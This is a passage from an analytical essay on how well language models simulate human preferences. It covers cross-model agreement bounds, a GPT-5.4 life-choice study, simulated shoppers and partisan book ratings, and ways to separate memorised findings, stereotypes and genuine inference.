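Suppose the truth contributes four units of variance, the shared error none and each model's own error one. Two models then correlate at 0.8, and each correlates with the truth at √(4/5) = 0.89. If the truth instead contributes one unit and the shared error three, the models still correlate at 0.8, but each correlates with the truth at only √(1/5) = 0.45. Positive reciprocity is a real example of shared error, since seven of the eight versions get the difference between women and men wrong.

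Low agreement is more informative, because models that differ widely can't all be close to the truth. If eight versions have an average correlation of *r* with each other, their average correlation with the real gaps can be at most √[(1 + 7*r*)/8]. This limit is 0.92 for the demographic gaps and 0.62 for the cultural ones. The actual rank correlation between real and simulated gaps averages about 0.20 across the 15 cultural scales, much lower than the limit. It ranges from 0.53 for traditional values to −0.46 for mastery, a scale of how much a culture prizes ambition and self-assertion.

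The low agreement is also evidence that the models did not all learn the same false stereotypes of national character, because they would then agree more than they do. Much of their error about countries seems to be specific to each model, so averaging several models would cancel part of it. Averaging would not correct the mistake about positive reciprocity, which the models share.

### Predicting which life people prefer

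*Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* seems to offer stronger evidence of knowledge. About 3,000 Americans chose between pairs of life stories in March and April 2025, and a March 2026 version of GPT-5.4 chose between the same pairs while playing an adult American. Two people who saw the same pair agreed 61% of the time. GPT-5.4 agreed with a person 66% of the time when it answered directly and 68% when it reasoned first.

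A model can match a person's preferences more often than another person does just by giving the most common answer, so a higher match rate does not show that the model understands that person better. If 70% of people prefer life A to life B, always answering A matches a random person 70% of the time, while two random people agree only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²).

The researchers make the same point and try to separate the causes. Some respondents saw the same pair again four weeks later, and they repeated their choice 74% of the time. From this the researchers estimate that people answer at random 30% of the time. They also estimate that, apart from this noise, an average of 20% of people prefer the less popular life in a pair. Under these estimates, a model that always identified the majority's favourite, but whose answers had the same small amount of randomness as GPT-5.4's, would correlate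 with people's choices at 0.38. GPT-5.4 reached 0.33, which implies that it identifies the majority's favourite in about 86% of pairs, or 92% with reasoning. The 86% and 92% estimates each have a standard error of about 12 percentage points.

A model would have to score above 0.38 to show that it knows how people differ. On the same assumptions, a model that knew each person's lasting preference would reach about 0.64. To close some of this gap, the team added each respondent's age, sex, marital status and number of children to the prompt, and then their answers to eight questions about attitudes, including risk, altruism and patience. Neither addition helped meaningfully. These traits may be poor predictors of which life a person prefers, and a regression on the human choices would show whether they are. Until then, the study is good evidence that GPT-5.4 knows what Americans generally prefer,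 but not that it knows how groups of Americans differ.

The study's trade-off estimates are a harder test of the model than its choice predictions, because they depend on how much people value each outcome. GPT-5.4's direct choices responded 1.27 times as strongly as people's to income and 1.84 times as strongly to length of life. The ratio of these figures puts the model's valuation of a longer life, in terms of income, at about 1.45 times people's. Its valuation of the absence of hardship at work was about a third lower than people's. Neither difference is statistically significant. Knowing only that longer and richer lives are better would not explain estimates this close to people's.

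Reasoning before answering improved the predictions but made the trade-offs worse, with a longer life valued about 2.3 times as highly as people value it. *Beyond Averages* (2026) reports a similar result for simulated shoppers, whose answers matched the human distribution less well when the prompt asked for explicit reasoning.

### Memory, stereotype or inference?

A model can predict a group's preferences correctly because its training data included the results, because it repeats a common stereotype that happens to be true, or because it can infer from general knowledge how people in certain circumstances behave. Only the last is reliable for a new question. The table shows what to expect in each case.

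| Source of success | Published results | New data that fit the stereotype | New data that contradict it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory of findings | Right | Little better than guessing | Little better than guessing |
| Stereotypes | Right where the stereotype is true | Right | Wrong |
| General inference | Mostly right | Mostly right | Mostly right |

Memory could explain why models state accurate distributions for economic games, since textbooks describe these games and researchers had published on the MobLab players by 2024. It explains less in the virtual GPS, where six of the eight versions failed to reproduce the link between patience and national wealth, even though economists have written a great deal about it. A model that can summarise this research evidently does not always apply it when answering as one person from one country.

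Two studies tested models on unpublished data, so the models can't have learned the results in training. The results of the life-story survey were not public when GPT-5.4 made its choices, though its training data may well have included other research on how people value income and health. *Beyond Averages* used a private experiment from 2010 on how Korean shoppers buy instant noodles under 12 kinds of promotion. The models reproduced the differences between promotions reasonably well, but not how much the quantities varied or how often people bought unusually large amounts. The models got general patterns right in both studies, but neither study compared demographic groups.

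The book ratings that Meister and colleagues collected are closer to a suitable test, because they were new and came with the raters' political party. Averaged over the five models, simulated Democrats were "very likely" to read a given book 25% of the time and "very unlikely" to read it 13% of the time. For real Democrats, the figures were 12% and 33%. The simulated answers look like the stereotype of the bookish liberal. Including the group's real answers to five similar questions in the prompt reduced the error considerably. Both the models and the crowd workers were harder to steer towards a group's views on books than on politics. That is discouraging for simulating economic preferences, which people seldom discuss as a matter of group identity.

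Testing a model on new data can't by itself show whether the model is inferring preferences or repeating stereotypes, because many stereotypes are partly true. A model that simulates women as more cautious than men will be right in most countries, even if it is only repeating a stereotype. Cases where people's beliefs about a group differ from the group's behaviour are more informative. For example, the British students in Exley and colleagues' experiments wrongly expected women to choose the equal split in the dictator game more often than men. If a model predicted that men and women in a new sample of such students would choose it equally often, it would be doing more than repeating a stereotype, provided it had not been trained on the earlier result.

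A new round of the GPS would offer many such cases at once. The existing answers date from 2012, and in some countries preferences may have changed since. Before the new interviews, researchers could record the distribution of answers each model states for each group, and the answers it gives when playing members of that group. If a model's stated distributions for Kenya proved accurate but its simulated Kenyans' answers did not, the model would be failing at imitation, and drawing answers from the stated distributions might fix this. If both were wrong, the model would probably lack the information, and rewording the persona would not supply it.
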